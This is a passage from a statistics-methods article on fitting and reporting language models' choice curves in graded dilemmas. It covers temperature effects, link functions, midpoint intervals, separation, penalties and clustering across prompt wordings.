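(with the unrounded figures). The one-word rule would have given 0.62, since it pushes any probability above one half further up.

| Temperature | Opens with rights | Breaks promise after rights | Breaks promise after outcomes | Breaks promise overall | One-word rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
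| 2 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.53 |

The rule fails because the sampler sharpens the distribution for each draw separately. At T = 1, the model breaks the promise in 56 percent of runs, but the more likely of its two openings, the one that starts with rights, usually leads to keeping it. Lowering the temperature makes that opening even more likely. At T = 0, every run starts with rights and keeps the promise.

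The share crosses one half between the two temperatures, so the 50 percent point must have moved past this stakes level. How far it moves depends on the rest of the curve. Suppose the level is N = 8, the chance of each opening is the same at every N, and the log-odds rise by 1.2 per doubling after either opening. The model then splits evenly at about 5 people at T = 2, about 6 at T = 1 and about 10 at T = 0.5. At T = 0 it switches at 13. Changing only the temperature therefore makes a large difference to a number that researchers might report as how many people it takes to justify breaking a promise.

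The slope also stops following the one-word rule. At T = 1, the slope at the 50 percent point is 0.62 per doubling, about half the 1.2 found after either opening, because runs with different openings switch at different stakes. Raising T to 2 lowers the slope only to 0.48, whereas the one-word rule would give 0.31.

Low temperatures favour the likeliest tokens, which may not belong to the framing that is more common at T = 1. Suppose the model has ten equally likely ways to open with rights, at 0.06 each, and a single way to open with outcomes, at 0.4. At T = 1 this model is indistinguishable from the first and also breaks the promise 56 percent of the time. At T = 0.5 the rights framing falls to 0.18, and the model breaks the promise in 84 percent of runs. Knowing only how often each framing occurs is therefore not enough to predict which way the curve will move. Real replies contain dozens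 or thousands of draws before the answer, and the sampler sharpens or flattens the distribution behind each one.

### A sweep at one price

Sun and Zhang looked for such effects in their diaper experiment. They held the price of Pampers at 31 cents, one cent above Huggies, and varied GPT-4o's temperature from 0 to 1.8, with 1,000 runs at each setting. They chose this price because Pampers led, but not overwhelmingly, so its share could rise or fall. Above 1.8, the replies became nonsense.

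Below a temperature of 1, the counted answers exaggerated Pampers' lead, as the one-word rule predicts, while the average probability of the answer token stayed close to the true share at T = 1. Above 1, the counted shares became more even, as expected, but so did the token probabilities, to a lesser extent.

The second drift probably arose because, at high temperatures, GPT-4o wrote less usual words before naming a brand and favoured Pampers less after those words. OpenAI's interface typically computes the returned probabilities from the raw scores, so temperature is unlikely to have changed them directly. Sun and Zhang therefore warn that at any temperature other than 1, even an average of token probabilities may not converge on the choice probability at T = 1.

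A temperature sweep at a single price cannot show whether the 50 percent point moved. Sweeping at 34 cents, where GPT-4o chose Pampers about half the time, would have been a better test, because the share of Pampers choices would have stayed near one half at every temperature if only the slope had changed.

### Choice sensitivity in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026), a study of decisions under uncertainty, gives better evidence on the slope. Helzner tested GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two kinds of choice at five temperatures each. In one task the model chose which of several insurance claims to send for investigation. In the other it chose among gambles on coloured balls drawn from urns, with prizes from $0 to $3. Some gambles specified how many balls of each colour the urn held, and others specified only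 part of the contents. Problems of this kind date to 1961, when Daniel Ellsberg used them to study how people treat unknown probabilities.

The model first wrote an assessment of each claim or gamble. It then chose among two to four of them, in 100 problems that Helzner presented three times each with the options in a different order. That made 300 choices per temperature. Helzner fitted the formula

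P(option r) = exp(α × η_r) / Σ_j exp(α × η_j)

where η is an option's expected utility, on a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. Helzner estimated the utilities and the model's implied probabilities from its choices along with α. The parameter α is a slope: it gives the change in log-odds per unit of expected utility. At α = 84, an option that is better by 0.01 wins about 70 percent of the time against a single rival. If the choice were one token drawn from fixed scores, α would be proportional to 1/T.

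GPT-4o's α fell as temperature rose in both tasks. A straight line through the five estimates for the gambles had a slope of −38.4 per unit of temperature, with a 98 percent posterior probability that the slope was negative. For the insurance claims, the slope was −24.6, with a probability of 99 percent.

| Temperature | Median α | 90% interval | α relative to T = 1 | 1/T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110.4 | 74.4 to 167.2 | 1.31 | no limit |
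| 0.3 | 106.9 | 72.6 to 163.8 | 1.27 | 3.33 |
| 0.7 | 99.5 | 65.4 to 154.6 | 1.18 | 1.43 |
| 1.0 | 84.0 | 57.1 to 126.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 52.2 | 35.5 to 80.3 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

Between temperatures of 1 and 1.5, α falls by about as much as the rule predicts, and the estimate at 0.7 is also compatible with the rule, given the wide intervals. The rule clearly fails at 0.3. Even dividing the top of the interval at 0.3 by the bottom of the interval at 1 gives a ratio of only 2.9, less than the rule predicts. Below 0.3, α hardly changes. *Temperature and SEU Sensitivity* (2026), the project's report on these gambles, gives a probability of 0.53 that α is higher at 0 than at 0.3.

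The shortfall probably occurs because the sampler is only one source of the variation that lowers α. At T = 0 the sampler adds almost no variation, but the model can still choose differently when the same options appear in a different order. Helzner shuffled the order because preliminary runs had shown position bias. Other choices may not fit any single set of probabilities and utilities. The formula has no term for either effect, so both count as randomness and keep α finite.

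A rough calculation shows how far this goes towards explaining the numbers. Treat 1/α as the width of the total noise, and suppose that it combines a fixed part with a part proportional to T, as independent errors combine:

(1/α)² = a² + (b × T)²

Setting a and b to match the medians at T = 0 and T = 1 gives predictions of 107, 95 and 68 at T = 0.3, 0.7 and 1.5. The observed medians are 107, 99.5 and 52. The prediction at T = 1.5 is too high but lies inside the interval. With estimates this uncertain, many other formulas would fit equally well, but this one has the right shape. It is nearly flat at low temperatures, where the fixed part dominates, and steeper once the sampler contributes more.

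The prior, the distribution for α that Helzner assumed before seeing the choices, is unlikely to explain much of the flattening. It had a median of about 33 and put most of its weight below 124, so it could also have lowered the low-temperature estimates. But when Helzner repeated the analysis with three other priors, the slope for the gambles stayed between −36.8 and −44.8.

Pooling answers to several wordings of the promise dilemma would flatten the curve in the same way if the wordings had different 50 percent points. Lowering the temperature would turn each wording's curve into a step, but the pooled curve would still climb gradually from the first step to the last.

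Helzner's α describes the whole procedure, since the temperature applied to both the written assessments and the choices. A follow-up with GPT-4o, also titled *Temperature and SEU Sensitivity* but subtitled *Risky Alternatives Extension*, helps to separate the two. It added 300 choices per temperature in which the prompt stated the probabilities, so the model had nothing to assess. Sensitivity in these choices also fell with temperature, which suggests that the assessments did not cause all of the original decline.

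### Why the Claude results settle less

Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no clear trend. At temperatures of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, the median α for the gambles was 85, 56, 82, 53 and 66. For the insurance claims it was 71, 53, 73, 71 and 55. The 90 percent intervals for both slopes include zero. Helzner calculated that the insurance study could reliably detect only a slope steeper than about −36. GPT-4o's slope on the same task was about −25, so the study could have missed an effect of that size in Claude.

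The results count against the 1/T rule for α in this set-up. Under the rule, α should fall fivefold as the temperature rises from 0.2 to 1. For the gambles, the median α rose slightly, and even comparing the top of the 90 percent interval at 0.2 with the bottom of the interval at 1 gives a fall by a factor of only 1.9. Fixed sources of variation could explain this if they were large enough in Claude to hide the variation the sampler added.

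Helzner suggests other possible explanations in *What the GPT-4o Temperature Result Showed* (2026). The same nominal temperature may produce different amounts of randomness at different companies, or affect a different stage of the procedure. Training may also have made Claude's choices stable while its wording still varied. The experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations. Two models given graded dilemmas at T = 0.7 may therefore not have been sampled in the same way. OpenAI also accepted temperatures up to 2 for GPT-4o, while Anthropic accepted a maximum of 1.

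### Which temperature to report

Researchers should report the temperature and any top-p or top-k limit with every choice curve they publish. If they can use only one temperature, 1 is usually the best choice. Without truncation, it is the setting at which the two readouts agree on average, even when the model writes something before answering. Results at T = 1 are also easier to combine with those of other studies, because nobody has to guess how a different setting changed the text before the answer.

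T = 1 is an arbitrary setting. Training determines how far apart a model's scores are, and a developer could halve every score and the temperature together without changing any probability. Using T = 1 for two models therefore does not make their slopes comparable. A researcher who wants to know how often a deployed assistant will disclose a secret should use the settings that assistant runs with.

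In a graded dilemma, low temperatures remove the variation that the curve depends on, although they make results look tidy and repeatable. In the promise dilemma, only three of the seven levels have choice probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95 at T = 0.5, compared with five at T = 1. At T = 0, the 50 percent point depends only on the most likely line of text. In the example with two framings, that line put the switch at 13 people instead of 6. High temperatures spread the probabilities out but also produce odd text, answers that don't follow the format and, at the extreme, gibberish.

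When answers are one word and each option is a single token, multiplying the slope at temperature T by T gives the slope at T = 1. For example, a slope of 1.71 per doubling at T = 0.7 corresponds to 1.2 at T = 1.

For longer replies, it is safest to measure at two temperatures, such as 0.5 and 1. Three stakes levels around the 50 percent point are enough for a first check. If the share at that point stays near one half and the slope roughly doubles at the lower temperature, the simple rule is a fair approximation. If the share moves by more than sampling error, the 50 percent point depends on the temperature, and both values should be reported with their temperature settings. Pooling the runs from both temperatures would mix two different curves.

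### When the provider fixes the setting

These comparisons are impossible on many current models. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user who tried to set GPT-5 nano's temperature to 0.1 got an error because the model supports only the default value of 1. OpenAI doesn't allow the temperature or top-p parameters for GPT-6 models with reasoning switched on.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* likewise tells developers to omit temperature, top-p and top-k. Both models always have reasoning available and adjust how much of it they do. They also don't accept prefilled answers, in which the researcher writes the opening words of the reply, such as "I choose to", so that the choice comes next. Researchers therefore cannot directly reduce these models to the one-word case.

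The effort setting, which controls how deeply the model reasons, is still adjustable. It changes the reasoning itself and not just the randomness of the draws, so it does not replace temperature. But like temperature in longer replies, it can move the curve by changing the text that comes before the answer. Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium effort and Claude Fable 5.2 to high, so a script that leaves the setting out will compare the two models at different levels. Setting effort explicitly avoids this, and repeating a few stakes levels at a second effort level shows whether the 50 percent point depends on effort.

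A researcher can also run the same dilemmas on a model that still accepts a temperature setting, such as an open-weight model or GPT-6 Luna with reasoning switched off. If the 50 percent point moves a good deal with temperature, the text before the answer matters in that dilemma, and a curve from a model with a fixed temperature deserves more caution. If the point hardly moves, that is only weak reassurance, because a model that reasons at length samples many more tokens and so has more chances to diverge.

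A curve measured at a fixed setting still shows how the model behaves as the company serves it, which is how most users encounter it. A report of the curve should give the model's exact version, the effort level and the dates of the runs, because the company may change the sampler without renaming the model. The slope needs the most careful interpretation, because nobody outside the company can tell how much of it comes from the model's scores and how much from the sampler.

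## Fitting the curve and stating its uncertainty

Suppose a researcher runs the promise dilemma 50 times at each stakes level, at a temperature of 1 and with one-word answers. As N rises from 1 to 64, the model breaks the promise in 1, 4, 12, 25, 38, 46 and 49 runs. A logistic fit to these counts gives a slope of 1.225 per doubling, with a standard error of 0.12, and a midpoint of 8 people, with a 95 percent interval from about 6.7 to 9.6. Both estimates are close to the true values of 1.2 and 8. But the interval reflects only chance variation between runs of one exact prompt, and the estimates depend on how the researcher sets up the curve.

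### Raw or logarithmic stakes

The promise dilemma counts stakes in doublings. A researcher could put the number of people straight into the formula instead:

log-odds = a + b × N

This changes the model of the choices, not just the units. On the doubling scale, going from 1 person to 2 moves the log-odds as much as going from 32 to 64, but on the raw scale only as much as going from 63 to 64. Fitting both versions to the same counts gives these predictions.

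| People spared (N) | Observed "break" answers out of 50 | Predicted, doubling scale | Predicted, raw scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 7.3 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 12 | 11.4 | 10.9 |
| 8 | 25 | 25.0 | 17.3 |
| 16 | 38 | 38.6 | 33.0 |
| 32 | 46 | 46.0 | 48.1 |
| 64 | 49 | 48.8 | 50.0 |

The raw fit puts the midpoint at 11.9 people, although the model's answers split evenly at 8. It also predicts that the model would break the promise seven times for the sake of one person, but the model did so only once.

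A standard measure of misfit is the deviance, twice the gap in log-likelihood between the fitted curve and a model that reproduces every count exactly. With seven counts and two fitted numbers, a correct model has a deviance of about 5 on average. The raw scale gives 29.3 and the doubling scale 0.2. (Real data would rarely fit as well as that. These counts are invented and lie very close to the curve.)

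The logarithmic scale has some precedent in research on people. In *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020) used one for the strength of evidence because equal steps in log intensity are thought to look about equally large. A language model may not respond the same way, so it is better to fit both linear and logarithmic scales and compare them. A power of N gives curves between the two. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* similarly fitted linear and power-law value functions for gains and losses for each participant, then selected the best by a criterion that penalizes extra parameters. The comparison needs a wide range of stakes, because the two scales are almost indistinguishable over a narrow range such as 8 to 12 people.

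### Logistic or probit

The choice of link function matters much less, since the logistic and probit curves for the promise dilemma nearly coincide. A probit fit to the same counts has its midpoint at 8 people and a σ of 1.44 doublings, and its predictions at all seven levels are within one answer of the logistic ones. Moscatelli, Mezzetti and Lacquaniti (2012), in *Modeling psychophysical data at the population-level*, say that data cannot easily show which fits better. They describe logit as numerically simpler and probit as the natural choice if one assumes a normally distributed inner response.

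The logistic and probit curves diverge in the tails. At N = 256, two doublings beyond the data, the logistic curve predicts that the model keeps the promise in about 1 run in 460, and the probit curve predicts about 1 in 4,000. A researcher interested in rare choices at very high stakes should therefore collect data there rather than extrapolate. The probit curve's thinner tails also make its fit more sensitive to a stray answer at an extreme level. Neither link allows for answers that ignore the stakes altogether, because an ordinary fit of this kind fixes the ends of the curve at 0 and 1 (Balestrucci, Mezzetti and colleagues, 2025, *Modeling Psychophysical Data in R*).

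The logistic link also suits a language model that answers in one word because it matches softmax, so its slope is in the same units as the gap between the token scores.

### From the likelihood to the midpoint

Write x for log2(N) and y for the number of broken promises among the 50 runs at that level. For any candidate intercept a and slope b, the log-likelihood is, apart from a constant,

ℓ(a, b) = Σ [ y(a + bx) − 50 × ln(1 + exp(a + bx)) ]

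with the sum running over the seven levels. This is the logarithm of the probability of getting exactly these counts if the curve were correct. Maximum likelihood picks the a and b that make it largest. For a logistic curve, this happens when two totals match: the predicted number of broken promises must equal the observed 175, and the predicted total of x over all the broken promises must equal the observed 779. Software finds the solution in a few steps, and here it is a = −3.675 and b = 1.225.

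The midpoint is where a + bx = 0, so

m = −a / b = 3.675 / 1.225 = 3 doublings, or N = 8

The likelihood assumes that runs at the same level are independent and have the same choice probability. This is doubtful for human subjects because they learn and get tired, as Moscatelli and colleagues note. Separate calls to a language model retain nothing from earlier calls, so the assumption is reasonable as long as the prompt, settings and model stay the same.

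The fit also gives the variances of a (0.1565) and b (0.0146) and their covariance (−0.0438). The slope, b, has a standard error of 0.12, the square root of 0.0146, and a 95 percent interval from 0.99 to 1.46.

### An interval for the midpoint

Because the midpoint is a ratio of two estimates, its standard error takes a little more work. The delta method replaces the ratio with a straight-line approximation near the estimates. Moscatelli and colleagues give the resulting formula:

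Var(m) ≈ [ Var(a) + m² Var(b) + 2m Cov(a, b) ] / b²

Putting in the numbers gives

(0.1565 + 0.1314 − 0.2628) / 1.501 = 0.0167

The standard error is the square root of this variance, 0.13 doublings. Leaving out the covariance would have more than tripled it, because errors in the intercept and slope largely cancel: a steeper line through the same middle point must start lower. The 95 percent interval is 3 ± 1.96 × 0.13 doublings, or from 6.7 to 9.5 people. The interval is symmetrical in doublings, so in people it extends further above 8 than below it.

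Fieller's method avoids the straight-line approximation. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains it as a test of each possible value of the ratio. For each candidate midpoint c, the researcher uses the variances and covariance to test whether a + bc differs significantly from zero, and keeps every c for which it does not. In the promise dilemma, this gives an interval from 6.7 to 9.6, so the method makes little difference there.

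The difference between the delta and Fieller intervals grows as the slope becomes less certain. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, recommends the delta method only if the standard error of the denominator is less than a third of its value. Here the denominator is the slope, and its standard error is a tenth of its value. With the same fitted curve but a tenth as many runs, the standard error would be just under a third of the slope. The delta interval would then run from 4.6 to 14.0 people and Fieller's from 4.0 to 16.2.

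Suppose the curve is nearly flat, with a slope of 0.10 per doubling, a midpoint of 8 people and 50 runs at each level. The standard error of the slope is about 0.054, so the data are compatible with no slope. The delta method gives an interval of about 1.9 to 34 people for the midpoint. Fieller's method doesn't rule out any midpoint, which is the better answer because a flat line might never cross one half. According to Franz, any method that always produces a finite interval for a ratio can fall arbitrarily far short of its stated confidence level.

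A third option is the bootstrap. In its parametric form, the researcher uses the fitted curve to simulate new counts at every level, refits the curve, and repeats this a few thousand times. The interval spans the middle 95 percent of the resulting midpoints. *Package {MixedPsy}*, the CRAN documentation for a package that fits such curves, describes the bootstrap as slower but more reliable than the delta method. The bootstrap allows for skewed errors and works for complicated models. But a standard bootstrap interval is always finite, so it too can fail when the slope may be zero.

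*Applying the Delta method in metric analytics* (2018), by contrast, reports simulations with samples of 50 or fewer in which Fieller's method seemed more accurate for some kinds of data, but a bias-corrected delta interval did comparably well and was simpler. For choice curves, Franz's one-third rule seems the better guide, because the number of runs matters less than whether the slope is distinguishable from zero. Fieller's formula takes only a few lines of code, so there is little reason not to use it throughout.

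### Which stakes levels carry the information

Some of the 350 runs are more useful than others. In a logistic fit, each level has a weight of np(1 − p), where n is its number of runs and p its fitted choice probability. Kosmidis and Firth (2018), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, call this the working weight. For a given n, it is largest where the model chooses each option equally often. A level's share of the information about the midpoint is its share of the total weight. Its share of the information about the slope is proportional to its weight times its squared distance from the midpoint, measured in doublings.

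| People spared (N) | Working weight | Share of information on the midpoint | Share of information on the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 3% | 16% |
| 2 | 3.7 | 9% | 21% |
| 4 | 8.8 | 22% | 13% |
| 8 | 12.5 | 31% | 0% |
| 16 | 8.8 | 22% | 13% |
| 32 | 3.7 | 9% | 21% |
| 64 | 1.2 | 3% | 16% |

Runs at N = 8 are the most useful for estimating the midpoint but add nothing to the estimate of the slope. The most useful runs for the slope are at levels where the choice probability is about 0.08 or 0.92, which here are N = 2 and N = 32. Runs at levels further out add little, because nearly every answer is the same.

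Moving all 350 runs to N = 4, 8 and 16 would cut the standard error of the midpoint from 0.13 to 0.10 doublings but raise that of the slope from 0.12 to 0.16. Splitting them between N = 2 and N = 32 would instead raise the midpoint's standard error to 0.16 and cut the slope's to 0.10. That split would also leave no way to check the shape of the curve, since a logistic curve can pass exactly through any two points. Seven evenly spaced levels are a sensible compromise for a first experiment, after which the researcher can add runs where they would help most.

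Even with plenty of data, the slope is usually less certain than the threshold. Zhang simulated 100 choices at each of 19 stimulus levels on a scale from 0 to 1 and fitted a logistic curve with extra parameters for lapses. In one condition, the 90 percent interval for the threshold ran from 0.484 to 0.517, and the interval for the slope ran from 15 percent below the estimate to 18 percent above it.

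### When all the answers switch at once

Suppose another model keeps the promise in all 50 runs at every level up to N = 4, and breaks it in all 50 runs at every level from N = 8 up. This pattern is called separation. Any steep curve with a midpoint between 4 and 8 fits the data well, and making it steeper always improves the fit. The log-likelihood approaches zero but never reaches it, so no finite slope is best. Kosmidis and Firth cite a 1984 proof that a logistic fit has an infinite estimate if and only if the data are separated.

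Separation can come from a strong effect or from too little data. With one run per level, the promise dilemma would produce separated data about 63 percent of the time, which probably explains why Sun and Zhang's one-run estimate is so steep. In a simulated drug trial with no real effect, *Randomization-based Inference for MCP-Mod* (2024) found complete separation in 18 percent of data sets with 49 observations, 3.4 percent of those with 98 and none of those with 490. With 50 runs per level, separation in a graded dilemma nearly always means that the curve is steep relative to the spacing of the levels.

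Software often reports an ordinary-looking number anyway. Kosmidis and Firth estimated the strength of basketball teams at a point in the season when the Philadelphia 76ers had lost all 17 of their games. The standard R routine gave no warning and estimated the team's strength relative to the San Antonio Spurs as −19.24, with a standard error of 845. Taken at face value, these figures give no evidence that the 76ers were worse than the Spurs, who had won 13 of 17 games. The standard error can also look normal, as Rusch, Sablica and Hornik (2026) show in *Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall*. In their data on trips to a lake, everyone who had paid the annual fee had made a trip. A logistic fit gave the fee a coefficient of 15.98 with a standard error of 603, but a fit with another link gave 0.72 with a standard error of 0.08. The only signs of a problem were warnings during the fitting.

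With one predictor, such as the stakes, a researcher can check whether the fitted slope is finite without special software. The researcher finds the highest level with any "keep" answer and the lowest with any "break" answer. If the "keep" level is higher, the answers overlap and the slope is finite. Otherwise the slope is infinite, even if the two levels are the same. For example, if the model breaks no promises at N = 4, 20 at N = 8 and all 50 at N = 16, the best curve is a vertical step at exactly N = 8. Regressions with several predictors need a formal check, which Rusch and colleagues provide in the R package divoRce.

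#### What separated data can establish

Although there is no best slope, there is a lower limit. For a given slope b, complete separation is most likely if the midpoint lies halfway between the two levels in doublings. The nearest levels are then half a doubling away, and the probability that all 100 of their answers fall on the correct side is

[ 1 / (1 + exp(−b/2)) ]^100

The other levels hardly matter at slopes this steep. The probability drops below 5 percent when b is less than 7.0, so at the 95 percent level the slope has no upper limit and a lower limit of 7.0 per doubling, almost six times the slope in the original promise dilemma.

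The 50 percent point almost certainly lies between 4 and 8, provided that the curve rises with N. If it were at 4 or lower, the chance of 50 "keep" answers in a row at N = 4 would be at most 1 in 2^50. The data give no reason to prefer any particular point in this range. Software typically reports a value near 5.7, the midpoint between the two levels on the doubling scale, or near 6 if the curve is fitted on the raw scale.

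#### Penalties and priors

Statisticians often make the slope finite by adding a penalty to the log-likelihood. The most popular penalty, proposed by David Firth, is half the logarithm of the determinant of the information matrix, which summarizes how precisely the data determine the intercept and slope together. The determinant shrinks towards zero as the slope grows, so the penalty eventually outweighs the gain in fit. Kosmidis and Firth prove that the estimates are always finite and that the penalty moves the fitted probabilities towards one half. With the original counts, it lowers the slope only from 1.225 to 1.207. With the separated counts, it acts roughly like adding half a "break" and half a "keep" at N = 4 and at N = 8. The fitted probabilities at those two values become 0.01 and 0.99, and the slope is 9.2.

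Another approach is to put a weak prior on the slope. *Evaluation of logistic regression models and effect of covariates* describes a common choice, a Cauchy distribution centred on 0 with a scale of 2.5, whose heavy tails allow large slopes. A normal prior is stricter and is equivalent to the ridge penalty in *Tuning in ridge logistic regression to solve separation* (2020). The methods give very different results on the separated promise dilemma, with priors on the slope per doubling and the intercept left free.

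| Method | Slope per doubling | Midpoint (people) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | no finite value | anywhere from 4 to 8 |
| Normal prior, standard deviation 1.25 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| Normal prior, standard deviation 2.5 | 7.4 | 5.7 |
| Firth's penalty | 9.2 | 5.7 |
| Cauchy prior, scale 2.5 | 11.4 | 5.7 |
| Plain limits | at least 7.0 | between 4 and 8 |

The counts are the same in every row, so the slopes differ only because of the penalties. The agreement on 5.7 people is no more informative, because it only reflects how the levels are spaced.

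Intervals from a penalized fit can also mislead. For Firth's estimate, adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a slope between 5.3 and 13.2, although the counts contain no evidence against a slope of 20. *Tuning in ridge logistic regression to solve separation* repeats the usual advice to use an interval based on the shape of the penalized likelihood instead. Kosmidis and Firth warn that even this interval must miss the true slope when that slope is steep enough. Firth's penalty causes a separate problem when most of the levels lie on one side of the switch. *Performance of Firth-and logF-type penalized methods in risk prediction* found that the penalty biased average predicted probabilities towards one half because it also acts on the intercept.

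Penalties are most useful when a separated curve is one of many, such as when a researcher fits 200 dilemmas and a few separate. For a single curve, reporting the plain limits and then running more levels is more informative. *Bring More Data!* concludes that collecting observations until separation disappears works but is inefficient compared with Firth's correction. But that study drew its extra observations at random from the same population, whereas a researcher with a graded dilemma can choose which levels to run. Fifty runs each at N = 5, 6 and 7 would locate the switch far more precisely than thousands more at 4 and 8. If the model always keeps the promise for five people and always breaks it for six, there are no whole numbers left to try between them, and "switches at six" is a complete description.

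### A thousand runs of one wording

More runs make the estimate more precise only for the exact prompt that the researcher used. Another version of the promise dilemma might call the secret a confidence, or mention the injuries first, and have its 50 percent point at 5 people or at 14, which more runs with the first wording would not reveal. Treating repeated runs as separate pieces of evidence about prompts in general is called pseudo-replication. As *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes, this shrinks the standard error by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of repeats, and the interval narrows with it.

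The design effect measures how much precision such repetition really buys. *GYROval* (2026) gives the formula

DEFF = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

where n is the number of runs per wording and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same wording. Dividing the total number of runs by DEFF gives the equivalent number of independent ones. Suppose that the 50 percent points of different wordings vary with a standard deviation of one doubling. At N = 8, ρ is then about 0.22. A thousand runs of one wording are worth between four and five runs that each use a fresh wording, while 50 runs of each of 20 wordings are worth about 85.

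The correlation between repeated answers can be much higher. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.97 in one analysis of numerical judgments by the open-weight model Qwen3-8B. Two answers therefore provided only as much information as 1.02 independent ones.

#### Clustered errors and hierarchical fits

The simplest remedy is to keep the pooled curve but calculate its standard errors from the differences between wordings. Clustered standard errors do this by adding up the errors within each wording before estimating their variance. A bootstrap can do it by resampling whole wordings, each with all its runs, as *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) does with prompts. Both methods need a fair number of wordings. According to *GYROval*, the usual minimum for clustered standard errors is about 50 clusters,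 and with 11 to 20, a test meant to have a 5 percent false positive rate has a rate of 8 to 12 percent.

A hierarchical model, also called a mixed model, gives every wording its own curve:

log-odds for wording w = (a + u_w) + (b + v_w) × log2(N)

Here a and b describe a typical wording, and u_w and v_w are the deviations of wording w, which the model assumes to be normally distributed around zero. The fit estimates the typical size of these deviations. The typical midpoint is still −a / b, but its interval now includes variation between wordings. The same equation can include a term for the order in which the prompt lists the options.

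The hierarchical fit also avoids the flattening caused by pooling wordings. If every wording has a slope of 1.2 and the midpoints vary by one doubling, a single logistic curve fitted to the pooled answers has a slope of only about 1.0, while the hierarchical fit recovers 1.2.

Fitting each wording separately and averaging the results is reasonable, but it ignores how precise each fit is. Moscatelli and colleagues compared this approach with a mixed model in simulations with eight subjects, which correspond to wordings here. For one size of slope difference, the mixed model detected the difference in 795 of 1,000 data sets, and separate fits detected it in 593. They also recommend a bootstrap that draws new subjects in each simulation. In one of their experiments on judging durations, the bootstrap gave an asymmetric interval of 792 to 866 milliseconds around a midpoint of 833, whereas the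 delta method would have given a symmetric one.

Suppose a researcher plans 7,000 runs of the promise dilemma. With 20 wordings and 50 runs per level, the 95 percent interval for the typical midpoint is about 5.8 to 11.1 people. A pooled fit that ignored the wordings would give an interval extending less than half a person on either side of 8. With 100 wordings and 10 runs per level, the correct interval narrows to between 6.9 and 9.2 for the same total number of runs. Once each wording's midpoint is accurate to a fraction of a doubling, adding wordings narrows the interval more than adding runs per wording.

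These intervals apply only to wordings like those in the sample. Twenty paraphrases of one story do not show how the model weighs promises against injuries in other stories. Measuring that requires varying the stories and treating each story, with all its paraphrases, as one cluster. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* groups its evaluation prompts this way. The interval from 6.7 to 9.6 is the right one for researchers who want to know how a specific product responds to one fixed prompt.

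### Fitting token probabilities directly

If a system returns token probabilities, the researcher can fit the curve without counting answers. With one-word answers, each level gives one value for the log-odds, such as −1.20 at N = 4. An ordinary straight-line regression of these values on log2(N) gives the intercept and slope. Kale and colleagues used the same kind of regression for people, relating the log-odds of participants' stated probabilities to the log-odds of the true probabilities.

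With token probabilities, separation no longer prevents fitting a curve. Suppose the model whose answers all fell on one side at N = 4 and on the other at N = 8 has log-odds of −5.2 and 4.1 at those levels. Fifty runs at each level would show no exceptions about a third of the time, but the token probabilities would still give a slope of 9.3 between the two levels and a 50 percent point at 5.9 people. Both figures assume that the log-odds follow a straight line between the levels, which readings at 5, 6 and 7 would test.

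Direct readings also make it much easier to tell whether the curve has the right shape. Suppose the log-odds at the seven levels are −3.9, −2.5, −1.2, 0, 1.1, 2.1 and 3.0. Each doubling adds a little less than the one before. The best straight line has a slope of 1.15, and the values lie below it at both ends and above it in the middle. This line crosses zero at 9.0 people, although the model splits evenly at 8. With 50 sampled answers per level, the bend would be smaller than its standard error, so the researcher would probably miss it. Detecting it reliably would take about 1,000 runs per level. With token probabilities, the researcher can see it from seven readings, as long as they vary little between identical requests.

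The regression has a weakness of its own. It gives a reading at N = 64, where the choice probability may be 0.97 or 0.999, as much weight as one at N = 8. Small errors in tiny probabilities, or a missing option with an invented value, can then tilt the whole line. A fractional logit avoids this. It uses the same log-likelihood as before but replaces the observed share of "break" answers, y/50, with the token probability q:

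Σ [ q(a + bx) − ln(1 + exp(a + bx)) ]

This formula does not require q to come from counts. It weights each level by p(1 − p), so the middle of the curve matters most. On the bent example, the fractional logit puts the midpoint at 8.5 people, closer to the true crossing than the straight line's 9.0. The disagreement between the two fits is a sign that the log-odds do not rise in a straight line. The usual binomial formula for standard errors treats each reading as one random answer. The researcher should instead use robust standard errors, which come from the actual scatter of the readings, and cluster them by wording if there are several wordings.

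Fractional logit has another advantage when the model writes something before answering. In the earlier case, the text before the answer leads to a "break" probability of either 0.05 or 0.41, equally often. The choice probability is the mean, 0.23, but averaging the two log-odds gives −1.65, which corresponds to a probability of 0.16. A regression on the log-odds of single runs would therefore estimate the wrong curve. Fractional logit uses q directly, so fitting it to every run's own probability gives the same estimates as first averaging the probabilities at each level.

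If the model's reasoning settles the answer before the model gives it, every q is close to 0 or 1, and the fractional logit becomes an ordinary logistic regression on single answers. If the answers also switch completely between two stakes levels, the data are again separated, and only testing stakes levels between those two can narrow down the midpoint.

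## Flat, stepped and irregular curves

A logistic fit summarizes any set of answers with a midpoint and a slope, whether the answers change gradually with the stakes, switch all at once, switch and then switch back, or hardly change. All four patterns appear in published studies of language models. In several cases, the model was not close to evenly split at the fitted midpoint.

### When the curve levels off below 1

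Suppose that in a fifth of runs the model in the promise dilemma applies a blanket rule of confidentiality and keeps the promise whatever N is, while in the other runs it follows the original curve. The lapse rate, which is the share of answers that ignore the stakes, is then 0.2. The model now breaks the promise in at most 80 percent of runs, however many people it could spare by doing so.

A curve with four parameters allows for this:

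P(break) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) / (1 + exp(−b(log2(N) − m)))

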